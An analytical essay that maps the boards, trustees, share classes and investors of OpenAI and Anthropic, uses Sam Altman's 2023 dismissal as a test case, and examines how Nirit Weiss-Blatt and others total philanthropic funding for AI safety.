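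## Boards, trustees and shareholders of OpenAI and Anthropic

Unlike shared houses and friendships, a board seat comes with written rules about what its holder may vote on. Analysts mapping OpenAI and Anthropic can look up who can dismiss the chief executive and who only attends meetings. Both labs have unusual rules, in that ordinary shareholders have put in most of the money but can't choose a majority of the directors.

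### OpenAI's directors

A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI since the lab's early years. In October 2025 the lab turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors.

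OpenAI's nonprofit board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three of them left that year: Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, who ran for president. The remaining six were on the board during the crisis of November 2023.

| Director | Job at OpenAI | Other organisations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Chair of the energy companies Helion and Oklo |
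| Greg Brockman | President, chair of the board | |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | |
| Adam D'Angelo | None | Chief executive of Quora; director of Asana |
| Helen Toner | None | Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; formerly Open Philanthropy |
| Tasha McCauley | None | RAND; had been a trustee of Effective Ventures in Britain |

An analyst could connect three of the six to Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funds Open Philanthropy. D'Angelo sat on the board of Asana, which Moskovitz co-founded. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, which was also the main funder of the Georgetown centre. Effective Ventures, an umbrella body for effective altruism projects, received large grants from Open Philanthropy. But only D'Angelo's tie was a board interlock, and it was with a company that sells project-management software. None of the three ties gave Moskovitz a vote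 at OpenAI.

Most of these people have left the board. Longterm Wiki's *Sue Desmond-Hellmann on Foundation board* quotes the list of directors that OpenAI published in October 2025. It still included Altman and D'Angelo, alongside Bret Taylor, the chair, who runs the AI company Sierra; Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Paul Nakasone, former head of the National Security Agency; Adebayo Ogunlesi; and Nicole Seligman. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that David Vélez, founder of Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, joined OpenAI's boards.

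Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who once advised Open Philanthropy, followed in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit. Stokel-Walker describes him more precisely as a director of the foundation and a non-voting observer on the company's board. A network map that showed both seats as the same kind of tie would overstate his authority over the company. He still has some authority through the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

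OpenAI's densest interlock is between its own two boards, because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's. This overlap may weaken the foundation's control, since it is supposed to check the company and the shared directors would be checking themselves. Analysts would normally take so many shared directors as a sign of strong control. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, worries that such directors will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter serves only on the foundation's board, which partly addresses this problem.

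### Anthropic's trust and its board

Anthropic gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the job of choosing directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, whose power would grow in stages until they elected a majority of the board. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

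| Trustee | Joined | Other post at the time | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Head of RAND | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 | Head of Evidence Action | By October 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | By October 2026 |
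| Richard Fontaine | 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | 2026 | Head of the Carnegie Endowment | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | 2026 | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | Physicist at Harvard | |

All five of the first trustees ran organisations that had received money from Open Philanthropy or through GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. Shah had also been a managing director of GiveWell. But a grant to a trustee's organisation is a loose link, and reflects how many grants Open Philanthropy makes more than anything about the trustee. A critic who presented these ties as a safety funder's hold on Anthropic would, by the same rule, have to count Stubbs, because Open Philanthropy has funded research at Harvard.

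The trust has moved away from the effective altruism circle. Christiano was its only specialist in technical AI safety, and nobody with his background has replaced him. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share-offering prospectus, concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Critics therefore object to the trust's membership for opposite reasons, some because they fear that a movement controls Anthropic and others because they want more safety expertise in charge.

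Most of the directors the trust has picked come from business. By spring 2026 they were Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, Reed Hastings of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft who also worked in the White House during Trump's first term. Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, of the investment firm Spark Capital, held the other three seats.

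Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, was a director of Anthropic until May 2024, when the company announced that he was leaving to concentrate on his grantmaking. This was a much more direct tie to a safety funder than the trustees' old grants, because a funder's employee held a voting seat on the board.

Stokel-Walker reports that the founders helped select the initial trustees, and quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier, who called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Trustees can also move to the company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees can't own shares, but that rule is less reassuring if they might later take a job that pays in shares. Cuéllar's move alone isn't evidence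 that he was lenient as a trustee. An analyst would need to know when the job talks began and which decisions the trust made between then and his departure.

Other ties between Anthropic and effective altruism are personal. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) cites reports that Dario Amodei had been involved with the movement since 2008 and that several co-founders with an interest in it once shared a house. Amodei said in 2023 that he was not an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* traces the friendship between Amodei and co-founder Jared Kaplan to a car ride spent discussing which charities do the most good. These ties are decent evidence of contact and some shared outlook among the founders, but they don't give anyone outside Anthropic a vote.

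### Votes without money, and money without votes

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that the company sold them at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion. Its five classes of stock separate ownership from control to an unusual degree. Lichtenberg (2026) explains the classes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the projected stakes of the two largest partners.

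| Holder | Class | Share of the company's value | What the holder can vote on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company owned by the seven founders | F (one share) | None | 50.1% of ordinary votes |
| The public and other ordinary shareholders | A | Most of it | 49.9% of ordinary votes, together |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T (one share) | None | Elects a majority of directors |
| Employees other than founders | E | None | A few specified matters |
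| Amazon | N | 14.7% | Generally nothing |
| Google | N | 13.7% | Generally nothing |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | N | About 5% | Generally nothing |

Small differences in voting shares can greatly change voting power. The Banzhaf index, one measure of that power, counts how often a voter could change the result by switching sides. A voter with 50.1 percent wins every simple majority vote, so the founders' 50.1 percent has all the power and the other 49.9 percent has none. If the public had 50.1 percent instead, the founders would lose whenever the public voted together. In its prospectus, Anthropic applies the founders' vote to the election of all directors except those the trust picks, which means three of the seven.

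The Anthropic founders' control doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares, and their combined shares make up a little over a tenth of the company. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with 2 or 3 percent of the company but still 50.1 percent of the ordinary votes.

According to Lichtenberg, the founders' share follows the split in the public's votes if most of the founders can't agree, and it disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven in it for 90 days. No founder, including the chief executive, therefore controls the vote alone. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave.

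Until then, the trust is less secure than its board majority suggests. From the beginning, Anthropic has allowed large enough majorities of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A map of only the trust's four board seats would omit these powers.

It is also unclear how far the trust's authority reaches in practice. Anthropic doesn't expect the trust to intervene in everyday business. Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The trustees can replace directors who handle such a decision badly, but by then the model may already be in use. At OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates makes the initial decision on release, and the safety committee can overrule it.

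### Safety funders as shareholders

Three investors in Anthropic also paid for AI safety work outside it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supports many safety nonprofits, led Anthropic's first funding round in May 2021. The round raised $124 million in total, which is the most Tallinn could have invested in it, not the size of his stake. Before the share sale, *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* named Tallinn among the early investors who stood to gain from it. Leading a round generally means negotiating its terms, which can give an investor influence at the time, but it doesn't imply continuing control.

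Moskovitz invested in the same round. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times article that describes him as a former non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not personally profit from selling it. The stake would have been worth billions of dollars by the time of the listing.

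The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit that received the shares, though many people assume it was Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. The recipient's identity matters for a network map because, if Good Ventures holds the shares, Coefficient Giving's main funder gains when Anthropic does. If another body holds them, the effect depends on what that body funds. In either case, the transfer removes the couple's personal profit but not the financial interest, because the nonprofit will have more to spend if the shares rise. Whether this compromises the evaluators that such money supports is a separate question.

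Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Anthropic still went ahead with the largest share sale in history. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an early funder directs the company, though it doesn't rule out private influence.

The third investor was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, led Anthropic's second round in April 2022, and FTX and its affiliates invested about $500 million. FTX's charitable arm also gave large grants for AI safety that year. The exchange collapsed in November, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the FTX stake at roughly 8 percent. The shares carried no votes, and FTX had no board seat. Its bankruptcy estate sold about two thirds of the shares in March 2024 for $884 million and the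 rest within months for about $450 million, mostly to institutional investors with no role in AI safety. The largest buyer was an Abu Dhabi fund.

FTX's money helped build Anthropic, but nobody from FTX could vote on how Anthropic spent it, and the tie ended two years before the public offering. An undated network map would still show FTX as one of Anthropic's most important ties.

### Sam Altman's dismissal as a test

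On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The episode is a rare chance to compare a map of a lab's board with what its members could do.

On votes alone, OpenAI's board could remove Altman and keep him out. Four of the six directors were enough, and no shareholder could stop them. D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as chair. They would have needed a fifth vote earlier in the year, when the board had nine members. The three departures made a majority easier to assemble, though they created no new tie between OpenAI and anyone else.

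An observer relying on the ties to effective altruism might also have predicted that the directors from those circles would stay in charge and turn to people they trusted. Some evidence supports this. Over the weekend, the board approached Dario Amodei about leading OpenAI and merging it with Anthropic. A good map would have shown that Toner had once worked at the Georgetown centre under Matheny, who was an Anthropic trustee by that weekend, and that McCauley worked at RAND, which Matheny ran. But Amodei declined, and his years as a senior researcher at OpenAI are enough to explain why its board would think of him.

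After the board dismissed Altman, Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to him, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which Altman's departure put at risk. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was set to return as chief executive. D'Angelo stayed on the board, Taylor and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined it, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left.

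A map of OpenAI's board interlocks that week would have shown neither Microsoft nor OpenAI's employees. Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, had left OpenAI's in March, and Microsoft had no seat of its own. Microsoft and the employees had power because OpenAI needed Microsoft's computers and its own staff more than either needed the four directors.

The directors' votes still gave them some leverage. Nobody could outvote or dismiss them, so Altman needed their consent to return. They obtained an outside investigation, and Altman and Brockman agreed to stay off the new board at first, though Altman rejoined it in March 2024. The directors' formal authority let them start the crisis and negotiate how it ended, but they couldn't force people to keep working at OpenAI.

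In its original statement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid". In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. She also accused him of lying to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo, at the independent directors' request, about Altman's conduct, and that he had for at least a year considered removing Altman.

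Some critics, including Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, attributed Altman's dismissal to the directors' belief in effective altruism. Others thought the board had simply been incompetent, because it gave Microsoft little warning and never gave the staff a convincing explanation. The outside investigation, by the law firm WilmerHale, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. It found that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

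The vote is hard to explain by ideology. Toner and McCauley, the two directors with the clearest ties to effective altruism, had only two of the six votes and needed D'Angelo and Sutskever, neither of whom belonged to the movement. Shared beliefs may have made Toner and McCauley readier to act, but the directors' testimony and the investigation both describe a conflict over honesty and trust. Even if the directors had reason to play down ideology afterwards, that would not explain Sutskever's memo.

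Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that companies' self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments have to regulate AI. Taylor and Summers disputed their account in a reply, citing the investigation's findings.

A repeat at Anthropic would differ in some respects. The trust's four directors could outvote the other three, and so could presumably dismiss Dario Amodei. OpenAI's employees could only threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's have some votes and, by Mowshowitz's account, could join the founders in overruling the trust. They also have a lot of money at stake, with options and other stock awards that Cameron reports were worth close to a quarter of a trillion dollars at the offering price. Anthropic depends on outside computing, with commitments of roughly $800 billion, so a supplier without a vote could still have leverage, as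 Microsoft did in 2023.

### The American ban on shared directors

Hoffman's departure from OpenAI's board also raises a question under Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American antitrust law of 1914 that forbids the same person to serve as a director or officer of two competing corporations. The government doesn't have to prove that the person passed on secrets or that customers paid more. In this respect the law resembles the Italian ban on shared bank directors.

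The ban applies only if each company's capital, surplus and undivided profits exceed a threshold that the government adjusts every year, which was about $51 million in 2025. It also does not apply if the companies barely compete, meaning that either company's competing sales are below about $5 million or below 2 percent of its total sales, or that each company's are below 4 percent of its own total. A director who was eligible when chosen usually has a year to leave after becoming ineligible.

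Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for several years. When he left OpenAI's board in March 2023, he cited possible conflicts with his investments in other AI companies. He had also co-founded an AI company, Inflection AI. His two seats may well have been legal. Microsoft's total sales in the year to June 2022 were about $198 billion, so the 2 percent exemption would have covered almost $4 billion of sales that competed with OpenAI's. Microsoft's competing sales were probably well below that. The exemption is most generous to very large companies, although a shared director at such a company could do a good deal of harm to a small market.

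After Altman's return, Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, and its executive Dee Templeton filled it. Observers can usually attend meetings and read confidential papers. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, when regulators in several countries were examining its relationship with OpenAI. It said the new board had made enough progress that the seat was unnecessary. Apple, which had reportedly been about to take a similar seat, did not take it.

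Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, cited Hoffman's and Templeton's roles in a lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department filed a statement on the law without taking a position on the facts. They argued that a director's resignation doesn't automatically end a claim under section 8, and that companies can't avoid the ban by using an observer in place of a director. In March 2025 the judge refused Musk's request for a preliminary injunction.

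The agencies' argument about observers makes sense if the concern is information flow. An observer can't vote to raise prices but can learn a rival's plans, much as the Italian banks' shared directors could see what a competitor charged. An observer's seat matters very little for questions of control, such as who could have dismissed Altman. The same tie can therefore deserve more weight in a map of information flow than in a map of control.

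Christiano's roles at the two labs would not have made him a shared director even under a broad reading of section 8. He left Anthropic's trust more than two years before he joined OpenAI's foundation, and a trustee is not a director or officer of the company. Section 8 also does not prohibit two companies from sharing a shareholder. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Shultz cites a report that it is also among Anthropic's largest private investors. Other parts of antitrust law can apply to such holdings, but section 8 applies only if the same person, or arguably two representatives of the same investor, serves both companies.

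## Nirit Weiss-Blatt's funding map and the public records behind it

Most of the money behind AI safety comes as grants, which give donors no shares or votes. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has spent several years adding up these grants. She maps hundreds of organisations concerned with catastrophic risks from AI and traces much of their funding to a few donors from effective altruism. Her total has grown from half a billion dollars in 2023 to almost three billion in 2026, partly because she changed what she counted.

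### How the total grew

In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's AI news, Weiss-Blatt wrote that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into the field. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy. The rest came mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Jaan Tallinn finances; the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects; and FTX's Future Fund. She used the funders' websites and two public collections of grant data, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. She left out work on nearer-term problems such as fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs.

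This total left out a large gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave Shiba Inu tokens to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit that later organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. FLI converted the tokens into $665 million with help from FTX and its trading firm, Alameda Research. *Test Information Space*, a page of saved links, includes a post on X in which Weiss-Blatt added the gift to two earlier summaries, raising one total from $500 million to about $1.1 billion and the other from $883 million to about $1.5 billion.

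By December 2024, in Techdirt's *2024*, the headline was $1.6 billion. An endnote explains that Weiss-Blatt had also raised her figure for Open Philanthropy from $735 million to about $780 million. In millions of dollars, the new total seems to be

883 + (780 − 735) + 665 = 1,593.

About 60 percent of the increase over the 2023 headline figure came from a gift made two years before Weiss-Blatt published that figure, so most of the apparent growth in funding was a correction. When the map made news again in November 2025, Roytburg gave the total as "more than $1 billion", which was true but lower than the figure Weiss-Blatt had published eleven months earlier.

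The gift also changes which donor FLI appears to depend on. According to the 2023 review, which omitted the gift, Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90 percent of FLI's funds. With Buterin's $665 million included, Musk's share is a few percent at most.

### The total of October 2026

Weiss-Blatt published the latest version in AI Panic on 17 October 2026, under the headline "Nearly $3 Billion". Five funders account for the whole sum:

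| Funder | Amount ($ million) | Share | Share squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 2,034 | 70.7% | 0.4993 |
| Future of Life Institute network | 486.2 | 16.9% | 0.0285 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 216 | 7.5% | 0.0056 |
| Macroscopic | 112.4 | 3.9% | 0.0015 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 30 | 1.0% | 0.0001 |
| Total | 2,878.6 | 100% | 0.535 |

The last column gives the Herfindahl index, a standard measure economists use to judge whether a few companies dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of the funders' shares, so it is 1 if one funder provides everything and 0.2 if five funders provide equal amounts. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. Here that number is 1.9, so the field is slightly more concentrated than it would be with two equal funders.

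The five amounts don't all appear to measure the same kind of money. Coefficient Giving's figure is plausible as a sum of past grants. The funder had given about $780 million by the end of 2024, and its public AI safety grants in 2025 came to roughly $400 million. To reach the figure, it would have had to give about $850 million in the first nine and a half months of 2026. People in the field expected it to give about $1 billion over the whole year.

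FLI's figure is harder to interpret because it is $179 million lower than the gift in the 2024 total. The amount a nonprofit has received can't fall, so Weiss-Blatt must have changed either the basis of the figure or her estimate of the gift. The word "network" also matters because FLI has set up a Future of Life Foundation, which aims to help start three to five organisations a year. A transfer between FLI and the foundation would appear in the records as a grant before it had paid for any research or campaigning.

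SFF mainly organises rounds in which evaluators recommend grants and donors then pay, so a list of its recommendations can differ from what grantees received. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, makes both grants and investments. According to the EA Forum, it gave about $30 million in grants in 2025 and had earlier invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds. An investment buys an asset that the funder can sell later, so it shouldn't be added to grant totals.

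Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, announced a $10 million AI safety programme in 2025 and was expected to give about $20 million more in 2026. The two amounts total the $30 million in the table, which suggests that part of the table's figure is a projection.

The five lines add up to the total, so it includes no other funder. The Long-Term Future Fund and FTX's Future Fund, both in the 2023 figure, have no line of their own. The same is true of Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and directed over $60 million in 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation, which was expected to give $250 million for work on AI risks in 2026. It can be reasonable to leave out an adviser like Longview, because its clients' gifts may already be listed elsewhere.

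The concentration index depends on these choices. It rises to 0.73 without FLI and falls to 0.50 with FLI at the full $665 million. A single year is also a better basis than a sum over more than ten years, which may not reflect dependence today because it includes grants that nonprofits spent years ago. Rough estimates for 2025, which include Longview and several smaller funders, give an index of 0.54, almost the same as the October figure. If the expected amounts for 2026 are right, the index will drop to about 0.38, mostly because of Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. That is equivalent to having between two and three funders of equal size.

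So the claim that one funder dominates the field holds despite the problems with Weiss-Blatt's total. But a single nonprofit can depend on that funder much more or much less than the field does. The 2023 review reported that the Center for AI Safety got over 90 percent of its funds from Open Philanthropy, which is a better measure of the center's dependence than any total for the whole field.

The index also treats the funders as independent of one another. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth invested in AI. Chen asked a few people in the field how likely the leading labs were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One replied that the AI model Claude had estimated 10 percent, but that their own guess would have been higher. In such a crash, several separate funders might have to cut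 their grants in the same year.

If AI shares hold their value, the October total may soon be small compared with new donations. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that Anthropic's and OpenAI's share offerings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Stan estimated the resulting gifts at $40 billion a year. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, one year's gifts would exceed everything in Weiss-Blatt's table.

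Much of the new money may pass through Coefficient Giving, which now offers free advice to other large donors, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. If it does, an index based on the organisations that pay out grants would rise, while one based on the people who supply the money would fall. The first index is more useful to a critic worried about one office choosing the field's priorities, and the second to someone worried about Moskovitz's personal influence.

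### Where the records are and what they leave out

An independent analyst checking these totals would first need to know which names to search for. GiveWell (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their donors, notes that Good Ventures still does all its grantmaking through the partnership with Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The same grant can therefore appear under Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving, depending on the record and the year. An analyst who treated these as three funders would count some grants more than once and badly underestimate how concentrated the funding is.

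No single type of record is enough:

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funder's own grants database | Grantee, amount, date and usually the purpose | Grants the funder chooses not to publish; later changes and repayments |
| US tax return of a private foundation (Form 990-PF) | Every grant paid in the year | Recent grants; what the grantee did with the money |
| US tax return of a public charity (Form 990) | Income, top salaries, and grants above $5,000 to American organisations | Donors' names; usually the names of grantees abroad |
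| British charity and company registers | Trustees or directors, and annual accounts | Often the individual donors; the income of many small companies |
| Tax return of a donor-advised fund's sponsor | Grants paid from all its accounts together | Which donor recommended which grant |
| Limited liability company | Usually little more than its registration | Its grants and its donors |

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gets the tax deduction when the money goes in and can recommend grants later. The charity that runs the fund, called the sponsor, is legally the giver. If Tallinn or an Anthropic employee recommended a grant from such a fund, an analyst with only the tax return would see a large financial charity giving money to an AI safety nonprofit, but not who recommended the grant.

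Limited liability companies leave a different gap in the public records, because they don't have to publish a list of their grants as foundations do. Open Philanthropy became one when it separated from GiveWell, but it published its grants anyway. Its large share on Weiss-Blatt's map is therefore partly a result of its openness, though it would probably still rank first if other funders disclosed as much.

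Tax returns also arrive late. An American charity whose financial year ends in December has until May to file and can extend this to November. If it makes a grant in January 2026, the public may not learn of it until November 2027. British charities have ten months after the end of their financial year to file. For the most recent year or two, analysts must rely on what the funders announce, so a map of 2026 will contain more voluntary disclosures and projections than one of 2016.

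Records of old grants can also need correcting. Effective Ventures agreed to repay about $27 million to the bankrupt FTX, the amount it had received from FTX and its charitable arm in 2022. A database of the original grants would still include that money.

Then the analyst has to decide which grants are for AI safety. Weiss-Blatt's $780 million total combines three Open Philanthropy categories: risks from advanced AI, global catastrophic risks in general, and building the community that works on such risks. The last two also funded other things, such as pandemic work and general effective altruism projects. But leaving them out would miss training programmes and community groups that supply AI safety with much of its staff. One solution is to publish a low total with only the AI category and a high total with all three.

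An analyst can check funding totals against the grantees' accounts. If a nonprofit's tax return shows $20 million in contributions for a year and the funders' databases show $15 million in grants to it, the other $5 million came from donors the analyst hasn't found, or from grants that fell in a different financial year. If the databases show more than the nonprofit received, the analyst has probably counted something twice, or has treated a three-year grant as if the funder had paid it all at once.

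### Counting the same money twice

Double counting happens most easily with regrants, where an organisation passes on some of the grant money it receives. In an invented example, a donor gives $10 million to Funder A. A gives $4 million directly to research nonprofits and $6 million to Regranter B. B keeps $1 million for its own costs and gives the other $5 million to research nonprofits.

| Method | Total ($ million) |
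| --- | --- |
| Add every payment: 10 + 4 + 6 + 5 | 25 |
| Add what the two grantmakers gave: A's 10 and B's 5 | 15 |
| Count only the donor's original money | 10 |
| Count only what reached the research nonprofits: 4 + 5 | 9 |

All the payments are real, and an analyst could find a record for each. The last two totals are the useful ones, because $10 million is what the donor committed and $9 million is what was available for research.

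Regrants also distort the measure of concentration. With the second method, A has two thirds of the money and B one third, which gives an index of 0.56, equivalent to 1.8 equal funders. But all the money came from one donor, so the true index is 1. Double counting makes the total too high and the field look less dependent on its main donor than it is, which would weaken a critic's argument about who controls the money.

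Such chains are common in AI safety. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Coefficient Giving supports, began making its own small grants in 2026. Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking programme, started with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others. Its grants could appear on a map three times, under the original donor, the Long-Term Future Fund and Lightcone Commons.

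Regrants between the five funders in the October total are probably a smaller problem, since most of them give away their own donors' money. The risk is greater within the FLI network, where the same dollar could count three times if an analyst adds the gift FLI received, FLI's transfers to affiliates and the affiliates' own grants. To prevent this, the analyst can mark each organisation as a source, a regranter or an end user and add up only the payments that leave a source.

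### Why other totals differ

Other writers have published totals from $330 million to $5.9 billion, and the differences come mostly from the boundary specification.

The lowest figure comes from an academic chapter, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, in which Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's grants for the field at $330 million by 2023. They define the sector as the actors and organisations that try to reduce extreme risks from AI "through and with private philanthropy". Weiss-Blatt draws a similar boundary, though she is among the field's fiercest critics and Siméon Campos belongs to it. Her figure of half a billion dollars for the same period also covers SFF, FTX and the Long-Term Future Fund, so the two figures are compatible.

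The chapter also shows how much one borderline case can change a funding total. Campos and Schiff include the 2015 founding of OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, in the sector's history and say that Musk and other donors gave it $1 billion. Adding that amount would have tripled Weiss-Blatt's 2023 total. But the $1 billion was a pledge, and OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

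The Chronicle of Philanthropy once counted $583 million in gifts to AI programmes and research. This is close to Weiss-Blatt's total for 2023, but neither figure supports the other because they count different kinds of gifts. The Chronicle's total includes $10 million from Reid Hoffman for a fund on AI ethics and governance and almost $2.5 million for a professorship in Toronto. Musk's $10 million for FLI is one of the few gifts that would belong in both totals.

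The Philadelphia Inquirer (April 2026) wrote that wealthy technology donors had spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" over the past decade on nonprofits and grants to persuade elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously. That is well below the $1.6 billion that Weiss-Blatt reported in 2024, but it leaves out a lot of technical research and presumably whatever part of Buterin's gift FLI had not yet spent.

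The highest total comes from a paper by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. *The $43 Billion Machine* (2026) says that effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic have already deployed $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion. About two thirds of the $5.9 billion is the $3.9 billion that Coefficient Giving has distributed for all purposes, including global health and animal welfare. Weiss-Blatt attributes only $2.034 billion of its grants to AI risk, so by her count almost half of the $3.9 billion went to other causes. The Bull Moose Project also includes donors such as Hoffman and Reed Hastings, who are not known as funders of AI safety.

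The claim is stronger in the group's press release. Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, writes that the groups have spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". But the summary of the report puts political giving at just over $611 million, about a tenth of the total, and it is hard to see why money for malaria prevention should count as support for Democrats. The 99.8 percent figure also has different meanings in the two documents. In the summary it is the Democratic share of all that political giving, while in the press release it is the Democratic share of donations from Anthropic's founders, board and employees.

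The $37.8 billion is a forecast, mostly of what Anthropic's founders will give away under their pledges, and it depends on the company's share price. At the November offering price, those pledges were worth about $112 billion. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, or when, so adding it to past grants produces a total with no clear meaning.

Even the totals for Tuna and Moskovitz's giving to all causes vary. Stanford PACS reports that the couple has given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, InfluenceWatch says that Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving have together directed over $4 billion, and Semafor reports $7 billion for Coefficient Giving, most of it from the couple. The figures have different dates, and Semafor's includes other donors. Because these totals cover all causes, quoting any of them as the AI safety movement's budget would be a mistake.

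Campos and Schiff focus more on the risks of relying on a few rich donors than on total funding. They mention the damage from Sam Bankman-Fried's downfall and suggest that a broader base of donors would make the movement more resilient. They also worry that close ties to AI companies may stop the movement's main organisations from funding work those companies would see as too hostile, and write that "the potential for conflicts of interest is real." To test this, an analyst would need to know which proposals the funders turned down, and none of the public records contain that.

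### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's map in a post about the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg reported that Sacks claimed "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had reshaped the American debate. His evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

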